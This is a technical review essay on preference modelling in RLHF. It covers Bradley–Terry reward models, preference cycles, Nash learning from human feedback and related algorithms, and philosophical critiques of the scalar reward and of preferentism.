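*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss into two parts. This loss is how much worse the model predicts choices than a predictor that knows the true choice probabilities. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that giving each response a single score cannot reproduce.

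The paper's example is the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. If the embedding cannot distinguish A from C, the model has to predict 1/2 for that pair. Judges' choices between B and the other two also average out to 1/2, so the averaged preferences contain no cycle and all the model's error is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but no scores can fit the cycle. The best prediction for every pair is still 1/2, and all the error is now agreement cost.

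Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the embedding became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they present as evidence of a tradeoff. They found the same pattern for rewards taken from DPO policies.

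The first finding is more convincing than the second. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction that the simpler one made, as the theory assumes, a reward model can give newly separated responses the same score as before, so the lowest loss it can achieve never increases. In the cycle example, the total excess loss is 0.057 per pair with either embedding. A rise in the total must have some other cause, such as incomplete training or, in the DPO tests, the use of a fixed policy instead of one retrained for each embedding. Richer embeddings reveal existing disagreement but cannot remove it as long as each response has a single score.

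### Is the order of the scores enough?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model has to put responses in the correct order but doesn't need accurate choice probabilities, because its purpose is to identify good responses. Applying a strictly increasing function to every true score doesn't change which response is best. The paper calls the correct-ordering requirement order consistency. The Bradley–Terry model meets it under suitable conditions, but it is also fitted to predict probabilities, which may be a harder task.

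*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes a simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. A classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as its score. Because the method doesn't model the difference between two scores, developers can use any standard classifier.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. They varied the number of labels and the share that were wrong, from 5% to 38%. For each prompt, they had a language model write 500 responses, selected the one with the highest fitted score, and measured its quality with a separate reward model that they treated as the truth. The classifiers generally selected better responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer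 than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results support the claim that developers can replace the Bradley–Terry loss without losing quality. But the labels came from the same kind of reward model that measured quality, so every response had one true score and all errors were random. The results therefore don't test what happens when the assumption of a scalar reward fails. With cyclic preferences, there is no correct order to recover. If opponents are chosen at random, a response's probability of winning is its Borda score, so with unlimited data the classifier and the Bradley–Terry model both rank responses in Borda order.

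Sun and colleagues also selected responses using only the order of the scores. RLHF with a KL penalty uses their sizes too, as the formula for the best policy shows. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.9 and 2. Selecting the highest score gives the same response in both cases. With a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.1, however, the resulting policy produces the best response 99.995% of the time under the true scores and 73% of the time under the fitted scores.

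Changing beta cannot correct this in general, because it scales every gap by the same factor, and here one gap is too large and the other too small. GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation doesn't correct it either. GRPO would turn the true scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the fitted scores into −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76. The middle response's advantage would rise from zero to almost that of the best response. Order consistency is therefore sufficient for choosing among finished responses, but not for training a policy with a KL penalty.

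### When RLHF respects majorities

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) responds to the Borda result directly, asking why RLHF works well if it can rank the majority's choice below another response. It considers two requirements from social choice theory. Condorcet consistency requires a method to rank a response first if it beats every other response by majority vote. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes on all pairs agree with a single ranking, the method returns that ranking.

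Xiao and colleagues note that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If judges compare every pair of responses to a prompt exactly once, each observed choice frequency is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beat. With five responses, one that beats all the others has four wins and the rest have at most three, so it comes first. If the labels agree with a complete ranking, the responses have four, three, two, one and zero wins, and the fitted order matches that ranking. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, RLHF meets both requirements, ranking an unbeaten response first and reproducing a complete ranking when the labels agree with one. In practice, a penalty or limited training has to keep an unbeaten response's score finite.

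The result is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is a single judge's choice. Suppose 60% of all judges prefer A to each of two other responses. If a separately drawn random judge labels each pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. With eight other responses, A wins all its comparisons 1.7% of the time. When A loses any comparison, the theorem doesn't guarantee that A comes first, even though most judges prefer it to each alternative.

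The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts offer a similar choice between a cautious response and a friendly one, their labels work much like repeated votes on the same pair. The fitted scores then reflect the average vote, and the Borda problem can return even if no pair has more than one label.

For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the majority label. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of others they beat in majority votes. In the colour example, blue comes first because it beats both other colours. This method meets both requirements for any set of complete rankings. Ordinary RLHF also meets them in practice, but Xiao and colleagues call this "largely incidental" because it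 results from developers saving money on labels.

Like SLiC's hinge loss, training on majority votes treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, so the score gaps no longer correspond to choice probabilities. This conflicts with another goal that Xiao and colleagues propose. They suggest that if 60% of judges prefer one response and 40% the other, a fair policy might produce the two in those proportions instead of always giving the majority's choice. They prove that a policy can do this for every pair only if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they do, ordinary RLHF can recover the necessary scores, but training on majority votes cannot, because it treats a 60% majority as unanimous.

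## Can a model be trained on preferences without a scalar reward?

Developers can train a policy on preferences without giving each response a fixed score. They train a network to predict which of two responses judges prefer, then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This approach can represent preference cycles, and it agrees with reward maximisation when the Bradley–Terry model holds and nothing restricts the policy. It has outperformed reward-based training in some experiments, but none isolates the effect of modelling cycles.

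### A game between two policies

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model instead of a reward model. It reads two responses to a prompt together and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They start with a language model that answers the question "which summary is better, 1 or 2?" and train it further on human comparisons. Without a scalar reward, the logistic link no longer restricts the probabilities, but the method still pools comparisons from different people.

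The preference model defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that judges prefer that player's response. The two payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. If P(p ≻ p′) is the probability that policy p beats policy p′, the solution is:

p* = the policy p with the highest value of min over p′ of P(p ≻ p′)

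A player can always get a win probability of 1/2 by copying the other's policy, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. By the minimax theorem, some policy does guarantee 1/2. If both players use it, neither gains by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues illustrate cycles with policies that produce numbers instead of text, and judges who always prefer the higher number. Each of three policies draws at random from one of the sets of ratings used in an earlier example: 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, although the judges' preferences between numbers are transitive. If the players can use only these three policies, the solution is to pick one of them at random. The solution becomes producing 9 every time if they can use any policy.

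When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the solution is the policy that always produces the response with the highest reward, A. Judges prefer A to any other response y with probability σ(r(A) − r(y)), which is at least 1/2 because r(A) is at least r(y). This policy therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent. If no other response has the same reward as A, any policy that sometimes produces another response loses to it more than half the time, so the solution is unique.

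This agreement can fail when the policy is restricted. In another example from the same paper, responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, and the policy must produce A exactly twice as often as C. Producing A two thirds of the time and C one third gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing B. But B wins 50.5% of its comparisons with that mixture. C's large lead adds a lot to the mixture's average reward, but its effect on the win rate is limited because the probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 100%.

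### What the solution does with a cycle

Suppose 30% of judges always prefer response B to response A, 35% always prefer A to C, and 35% always prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random between the responses in the other two pairs. Judges therefore prefer B to A 65% of the time, A to C 67.5% of the time, and C to B 67.5% of the time. The Nash policy produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons against each response. Munos and colleagues think this policy reflects a divided population better than one that always gives the same response.

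A Bradley–Terry reward is slightly higher for A, so without a KL penalty RLHF would always produce A. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, RLHF would switch entirely to B, while the Nash policy's probabilities would change by at most six percentage points. The difference is smaller in practice because a KL penalty also smooths RLHF's policy. With a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.1, RLHF's best policy in the original example produces A 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%.

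Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. With q for the reference policy, it satisfies:

p*(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(P(y ≻ p*) / β)

The penalised Nash policy has the same form as RLHF's best policy, except that a response's chance of beating the policy's own output replaces the reward. Because that chance is a probability instead of log-odds, the two policies differ even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With only two responses, the Nash policy matches IPO's, which favours the preferred response less strongly than RLHF's does at the same beta. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that using log-odds as the payoff removes the difference from RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model.

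### Algorithms that search for the equilibrium

The simplest method is self-play, in which the policy generates two responses and training makes the preferred one more likely. Training may not settle when preferences form a cycle. Suppose judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy produces A too often, training moves it towards C, then B, then back to A. The average of all the policies so far can approach the equilibrium while the latest one keeps moving around it, but using that average would require storing every past version of the language model.

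Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this by making the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. MD stands for mirror descent, a general optimisation method. With η for the learning rate, each update has two steps:

1. Form the opponent: m(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − ηβ) · q(y)^(ηβ)
2. Calculate the new policy: p_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m))

One example is a cycle in which each preference has probability 2/3, with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and η = 1. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the opponent's probabilities are 0.573, 0.213 and 0.213. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The new policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.57, 0.20 and 0.23, which is closer to the equilibrium of one third each.

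Each update still assigns every response a number, its chance of beating the current opponent. Unlike a reward, this number changes as the opponent changes.

With a suitable decreasing learning rate, the latest policy provably converges, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak when β is small. Munos and colleagues used a β of 0.008 and 10,000 updates, which gives a bound of 12.5, so the policy could still be far from the equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately. Their language-model version instead takes ordinary gradient steps, and it mixes the two policies one token at a time, which doesn't give exactly the opponent in the theorem.

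Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) omits the mixture. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generating several responses to each prompt and estimating each one's average win probability, P(y ≻ p), against the current policy p. SPPO then uses a squared-error loss to move the policy towards p(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ p)). Its guarantee covers only the average of all the policies, not the last one.

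*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) improves the convergence guarantee by computing each update in two steps. EGPO first makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. With a KL penalty, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each update, whereas Nash-MD's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. Without a penalty, EGPO needs about 1/ε updates to reach an error of ε, compared with about 1/ε² for SPPO. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Random noise in the updates adds a fixed amount to the final error without slowing convergence.

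EGPO is also easier to implement faithfully. In many earlier methods, each new policy is the solution to its own optimisation problem. Developers can only approximate that solution with a few gradient steps, and the approximation errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues show that each EGPO update is equivalent to a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss that uses newly generated responses.

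### Giving each response a vector

A network that reads two responses at once has to run separately for every pair. The General Preference Model avoids this by giving each response a vector, a short list of numbers, and calculating preferences from the vectors. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring A to B are:

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The product is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes its sign, so the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A always add to 1. A network that reads the responses in order doesn't guarantee this, because it may favour whichever comes first.

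Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.866) and C is (−0.5, −0.866). The vectors point in directions a third of a turn apart and produce a cycle:

| Pair | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| B and C | (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| C and A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 | 0.866 | 0.70 |

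The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If each response's vector is its score followed by a 1, the product is r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), or r(A) − r(B).

Two-dimensional vectors cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. D beats A only if A's direction lies within half a turn anticlockwise of D's. No half-turn can contain all three of A, B and C, because they are spread evenly around the circle. Huang and colleagues prove that vectors with four or more dimensions can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members.

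Their alternative, the hybrid reward-cyclic model, adds a scalar score to the vector:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (antisymmetric product of the vectors of A and B)

If A, B and C have scores of 0 and D has a score of 3, D's log-odds against each of the others are at least 2, whatever the direction of its vector, because the product of two vectors of length 1 is never below −1 in this example. D therefore beats each of them with a probability of at least 0.88.

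The hybrid model relies on the mathematical result that any set of log-odds splits into a transitive part, made of score differences, and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. In the example from earlier sections, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.8 and A to C with 0.8. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all three responses, including itself.

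| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| A over C | 1.39 | 1.67 | −0.28 |

These preferences are transitive but still have a cyclic part, since one score per response can't reproduce them exactly.

A trained hybrid model may not separate the two parts this cleanly. The split requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one of Huang and colleagues' models the average was about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the vectors may therefore have captured some of the transitive preferences, so the size of the learned vector term does not measure how cyclic the judges' preferences are.

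### A Markov chain of better responses

Koriyama and Liang use pairwise preferences without setting up a game. From a response x, their method draws a new response y with probability proportional to q(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) increases with judges' preference for y over x. Repeating this step gives a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. The trained policy is the distribution that the chain settles into.

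If U(x, y) is r(y) − r(x), the term for x is the same for every y and cancels, so each draw has probability proportional to q(y) · exp(r(y)). This is RLHF's optimal policy with a beta of 1, and the chain reaches it in one step. When preferences have a small cyclic part, the first step gives nearly the RLHF policy, with each response's average log-odds as its reward, and the second step adds most of the correction for the cyclic part. The Nash solution has nearly the same correction. In a simulation with 20 responses, the Markov and Nash policies were almost identical.

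How fast the chain settles depends on the largest error that remains when scores fit U as closely as possible. With a beta of 1, this error is 0.28 in the table above, so each step reduces the distance to the final distribution to at most 28% of its previous value. With a beta of 0.1, the log-odds in U are ten times larger, and so is their cyclic part, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.4% per step. Koriyama and Liang's algorithm for the Nash solution has a better guarantee in this case, because its error, measured as a KL divergence, falls by at least 11% per update.

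Koriyama and Liang argue that the chain has a practical advantage because it can improve on a response that a user has already rejected. Suppose three people rank three responses so that the majority preferences form a cycle. The Nash policy produces each response a third of the time, so a person needs three draws on average to get their favourite. If each new response is instead the one that most people prefer to the last, the average falls to two. But showing the three responses in random order without repeats also takes two draws on average, so the advantage in this example comes from not repeating a response. They present theory and simulations, and leave the application to language models to future work.

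### Do the gains come from modelling cycles?

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies based on T5X-L, a Google language model, and had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge their summaries. It preferred the best Nash-MD policy's summaries to those of an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. Both policies learned from newly generated responses, so on-policy data alone does not explain the difference.

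Several other differences could explain this result. Nash-MD generated two responses per update instead of one. Its preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model, predicting about 78% of human choices at its peak compared with 76%. The result also depended heavily on how much of the reference policy was mixed into the opponent. The 59.8% comes from the best of six settings, and the others scored between 28% and 56% against RLHF. Munos and colleagues state that the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior.

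Cycles between policies are an unlikely explanation. The paper reports PaLM 2's preferences between every pair of 14 policies, and a single ranking fits all of these preferences to within the margin of error. Preferences between individual summaries may still have formed cycles that averaging hid.

Huang and colleagues compared preference models more directly by training Bradley–Terry, General Preference and hybrid models on the same 80,000 comparisons. They then measured how often each model picked the right answer from four candidates on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table gives average accuracy, using the better vector length for each model.

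| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains of 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points over Bradley–Terry are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. For instance, removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 changed the hybrid model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. Most of the benchmark measures whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so higher accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has captured cyclic preferences.

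They then used these models to train policies. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, SPPO with Bradley–Terry preferences raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 38.4% to 48.8%. The hybrid model with a modified version of SPPO reached 52.2%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. About three quarters of the gain was therefore achieved with the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cycles. That part must come from further training on the policy's own new responses, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of fresh data.

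The remaining 3.4 points are not clearly due to cycles either. In round t, the modified version of SPPO multiplies the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t.

| Round | Weight of the transitive part | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

With preference models based on Gemma-2B-it, this schedule raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than the hybrid model achieved with constant weights. The best result thus came from giving the cyclic part less weight than the model had learned for it. Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid model outperformed Bradley–Terry under ordinary SPPO too. This is better evidence that the vectors help, though they may have helped by capturing transitive preferences more accurately.

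A clearer test would change only whether the preference model can represent cyclic preferences, and keep the training data, the number of generated responses and the algorithm the same. It would also include prompts on which a separate group of judges had shown such preferences.

### Cost, random answers and noise

Comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of compute when there are many of them. With 64 responses to a prompt, a network that reads two at a time has to run 2,016 times, or twice that to cover both orders, whereas a reward model runs 64 times. The General Preference Model and the hybrid model also need only 64 runs, followed by vector calculations that take little compute. Nash-MD avoids most of the computation by comparing each new response with only one other.

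A mixed policy can also give different answers to the same question. This matters less when one response beats every alternative, because without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives that response. When preferences form a cycle, the guarantee applies only before the policy produces a response. If each preference in a three-response cycle has probability 2/3, the Nash policy ties with every other policy, but whichever response it produces, two thirds of judges would prefer one of the others. Every policy has this problem when preferences are cyclic, but randomising at least avoids favouring the same judges each time.

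Koriyama and Liang also question whether a policy should prepare for the worst possible opponent, which they consider more pessimistic than maximising a reward. Users judge the responses they receive and do not search for a policy that beats the one they are using. But a policy trained against one fixed opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. When Munos and colleagues trained a policy only to beat the starting model, it won 94% of comparisons with that model but 15% with the RLHF policy.

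The experiments are small by the standards of commercial models. Munos and colleagues trained only summarization models, and Huang and colleagues used a policy with 9 billion parameters for their larger-scale test. These results give little evidence about how the methods would perform in large deployed models or whether developers use them there.

Researchers who regard cycles as noise have another reason to keep scalar scores. A model that can represent any pattern of preferences can also fit random errors, and with one comparison per pair it has no repeated judgments to average them out. Scores limit this by combining evidence from many pairs. However, some cycles, such as those in the Condorcet paradox, do not come from errors. Whether representing them matters more than avoiding overfitting depends on how large the systematic cycles are. If they are small relative to beta, Koriyama and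 Liang's results imply that the Nash and Markov policies stay close to RLHF's, provided that all three use log-odds, so ignoring the cycles would make little difference.

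## Is the Bradley–Terry model a hard core, and what would count as abandoning it?

Researchers do not treat the whole Bradley–Terry model as a hard core. They have criticised it, altered its formula since 2017 and published methods that do without it. The scalar reward is a stronger candidate because researchers have kept it through almost every change of data, judge and loss. However, they may have kept it more because training algorithms require a number than because they decided to protect it. A broader candidate is the view that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences. A new method can abandon one of these candidates and keep another.

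### What Lakatos required of a core

Lakatos set out his criteria in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Alan Musgrave. He wrote that a hard core develops slowly through trial and error, so a young field may not have one yet. Once a hard core exists, scientists choose to protect it by directing anomalies at the protective belt.

Researchers also follow a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving their models. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity because his own third law required it, not because an astronomer had reported an error. So a change to the protective belt is not always a response to a failed prediction.

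Lakatos thought scientists might have to abandon the hard core if the programme stopped predicting new facts. In his 1968 paper, he added that criticism alone does not eliminate a programme. A rival usually has to do better, and a programme that loses one contest can recover with a new version that makes successful predictions.

These criteria come from the natural sciences, whereas RLHF is mostly engineering. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of human values. A developer can optimise against a reward model without believing that people choose by comparing scores.

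The comparison with Lakatos can still be useful. Carter points out, in a discussion of research programmes, that core principles are strictly rules, which can be shown to be useful but are neither true nor false. We can therefore ask whether researchers follow the rule "always explain choices by a difference between two scores", whatever they believe about judges. A reasonable counterpart to a new fact is a correct prediction about responses that no judge has compared. By the standard described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prediction should also not be available from rival theories or common knowledge, so predicting that judges prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one would earn little credit.

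### Have researchers protected the likelihood?

Several repairs fit the pattern of a protected core. Christiano and colleagues added an allowance for random answers, Llama 2 added a margin, and SimPO divides a response's score by its length. All three kept the logistic function of a score difference in the loss. Other work, including Skywork-Reward-V2 and a paper by Yu and colleagues, instead cleaned the data to reduce preference cycles.

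Lakatos's example of Prout's theory shows why such cleaning can be reasonable and still miss the cause. In 1815, the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and kept looking for better ways to purify them.

They were right that the samples were mixtures, but chemical purification could not separate the parts. Chlorine has two isotopes, with weights of about 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions. Roughly three quarters of the atoms are the lighter isotope, so the average weight is 35.5. Preference data could be a similar mixture. If cycles in the data come from careless clicks, removing bad labels should help. If they come from groups of judges with different but consistent preferences, the pooled scores are averages, like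 chlorine's weight, and researchers would have to separate the judges.

The repairs also differ in how much they predict. The allowance for random answers implies that judges choose the worse response at least 5% of the time, even when the difference is obvious, and researchers could check this. Removing cycles makes no such prediction and only restricts the model to the choices that fit it. Lakatos accepted that a theory could have unexplained exceptions as long as scientists regarded them as problems, but deleting the exceptions makes them easier to forget.

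The evidence against a protected core is stronger. Some of these repairs changed the formula they were supposed to protect, as if a Newtonian had dealt with an anomaly by changing the law of gravitation. Allowing for random answers breaks the loop condition, and Llama 2's margin changes what a score gap means.

People who use the model also criticise it. Lambert calls it an approximation, Bai and colleagues questioned using its scores directly as rewards, and Sun and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers as a replacement. Researchers following a negative heuristic would have turned their attention elsewhere. Azar and colleagues presented IPO at an established conference on AI and statistics, which suggests that proposing a replacement does little harm to a researcher's career. This evidence is incomplete because publication records do not show which ideas researchers decided not to pursue.

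Convenience could also explain why the formula lasts. It takes one line of code, and the main alternative curve gives almost the same probabilities for evenly matched responses. To tell whether researchers are protecting the formula or just find it convenient, we would need to know why they reject alternatives. Rejecting an alternative because it performed no better is an ordinary engineering decision, while rejecting it because "there must be a score behind these choices" would be the kind of protection Lakatos described.

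### Is the scalar reward the core?

The scalar reward has lasted longer than the logistic link. IPO changes the loss, KTO changes the data, and rubrics and automatic checks remove the fitted choice model, but all of them still give each response one number for training.

Lambert and colleagues trace this number to older fields. They identify four assumptions in the history behind RLHF:

- Human preferences and goals exist.
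- All of them can be quantified and measured.
- A higher reward corresponds to better behaviour.
- Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions.

None of the four mentions the logistic function. Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning comes from control theory, where engineers can often define success exactly, for example as minimal energy use. The reward is then a fixed function of the situation and the action. Human preferences change with experience, and Lambert and colleagues doubt that methods designed for fixed rewards can be applied to them without new problems.

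This history makes the scalar reward a plausible candidate for the core, but there is a simpler possible explanation for its survival. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a number to maximise, so teams that already have these algorithms will look for a number to supply. If that explains the scalar reward's survival, methods without one should spread as they become cheaper and easier to run. If researchers dismissed such methods without a trial even when they matched reward-based training in cost and quality, that would be evidence of a protected core. Nash learning is too recent, and its tests are too small, to settle the matter.

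### Are preferences themselves the core?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the dominant approach to alignment has a wider commitment, which they call preferentism. It consists of four theses:

- People act approximately so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
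- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with several people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these theses as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They class RLHF and DPO as methods that represent human preferences with a reward or utility function.

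The Bradley–Terry formula plays a small part in this picture. Researchers often assume that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(bU), where U is the option's expected utility and b measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. (This b is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) With two options, the assumption becomes:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(b(U(A) − U(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores of bU. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, including random-utility models with different noise. Replacing the logistic link would not answer their main objections, because the person would still be modelled as maximising a utility with some errors.

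Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a utility function leaves out information about people's preferences. Someone may have no settled preference between an honest reply and a kind one, because the two values have no common measure. People also construct preferences from reasons, which a choice between two responses does not record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. For other tasks, they propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and negotiated by the people affected.

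Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, preferentism includes a normative claim, that AI systems should satisfy preferences, which no set of comparisons could refute. Even its descriptive part is hard to test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour cannot rule out people acting against their own preferences. In the formula above, reversing the signs of both b and U leaves every choice probability unchanged. The data would therefore be the same whether a person usually picks what they want or has the opposite wants and usually picks what they don't want.

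Lakatos did not require a core to be testable by itself. One of his examples was the view of Descartes's followers that all natural processes work like clockwork. In his 1970 essay, he judged such a principle by whether the theories built around it keep predicting new facts. Preferentism could be a core of this kind.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the view is widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their review builds on the critique of preferentism, and they warn that replacing human annotators with language models could make it harder to contest the values that developers train into a system.

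The review is better evidence of an unexamined habit than of a protected core, because a researcher who never defines values has not decided to defend a theory of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list years of debate about the four theses and complain that ordinary practice does not yet reflect it. Ignoring a debate can have the same effect as protecting an assumption, but Lakatos was describing people who know about the anomalies and decide what to blame for them.

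Developers can also train on preferences without being preferentists. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) extends the critique, arguing that part of the problem is relying on preferences without discussing what they are supposed to represent. Li gives the example of an AI system for hospitals. Nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, although both accept the same principles of medical ethics. Pooling their choices could hide these differences, and the choices alone would not reveal their shared principles.

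### What are the judges supposed to contribute?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who compare responses. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. The Bradley–Terry model serves a different purpose in each role.

If judges extend the designers' views, there is one set of preferences to recover and disagreement is mostly error. Pooling and a scalar reward are then reasonable, provided the designers' own preferences are consistent. But the size of a score gap may mislead. Suppose judges reproduce the designers' choice 90% of the time on one pair and 60% on another. The fitted gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, but the difference could mean only that the second choice was harder to guess. The designers might care more about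 that choice than about the first.

InstructGPT largely followed this approach. According to Coyne, OpenAI generally rejected prospective judges who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The similarity between groups of InstructGPT judges, which looked like support for pooling, may therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose them.

Judges can also be asked about matters of fact, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct. Suppose one expert, who is right 90% of the time, says that response A is correct, and three other judges, each right 60% of the time, say B. If their errors are independent and both responses were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 to 1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled votes scores B higher, because B has three votes and A has one. Pooling is a problem here because the judges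 differ in expertise, even if they agree on values.

If judges are instead evidence of what a community prefers, developers want to know the proportions themselves. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the percentages and not excluding judges for disagreeing. This role requires the Bradley–Terry model to describe preferences most accurately. If nobody compared two responses, developers would use the model to estimate the percentage for that pair from other comparisons, and the estimate would misrepresent the community's preferences if the loop condition did not hold.

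Judges with authority are more like a small legislature. Coyne argues that judges could have this authority if developers chose them as a random or representative sample of the public and agreed to follow their decisions. The Bradley–Terry fit is then a voting rule, and the main question is whether it is fair, since it can rank another response above the majority's first choice. Even if the model described the voters perfectly, that would not show that they ought to accept the rule.

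Coyne notes that the papers that introduced DPO, IPO and KTO are compatible with all of these roles because they take the preference data for granted. Using these methods therefore does not commit a developer to preferentism. A developer could use DPO to learn which medical answers experts consider correct, treating their choices as evidence of the truth. Coyne also recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as extension for tone, evidence for factual accuracy and authority for deciding when to avoid a political question. One company could then need the Bradley–Terry model as a description for some qualities and only as a convenient tool for others.

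### A test for repairs and departures

The table compares six methods with the four parts of the Bradley–Terry commitment.

| Method | Comparison data | Scalar reward | Logistic link | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with Thurstone's normal curve | Kept | Kept | Replaced | Kept |
| IPO | Kept | Kept as a training target | Dropped | Kept |
| KTO | Dropped | Kept | Replaced | Kept |
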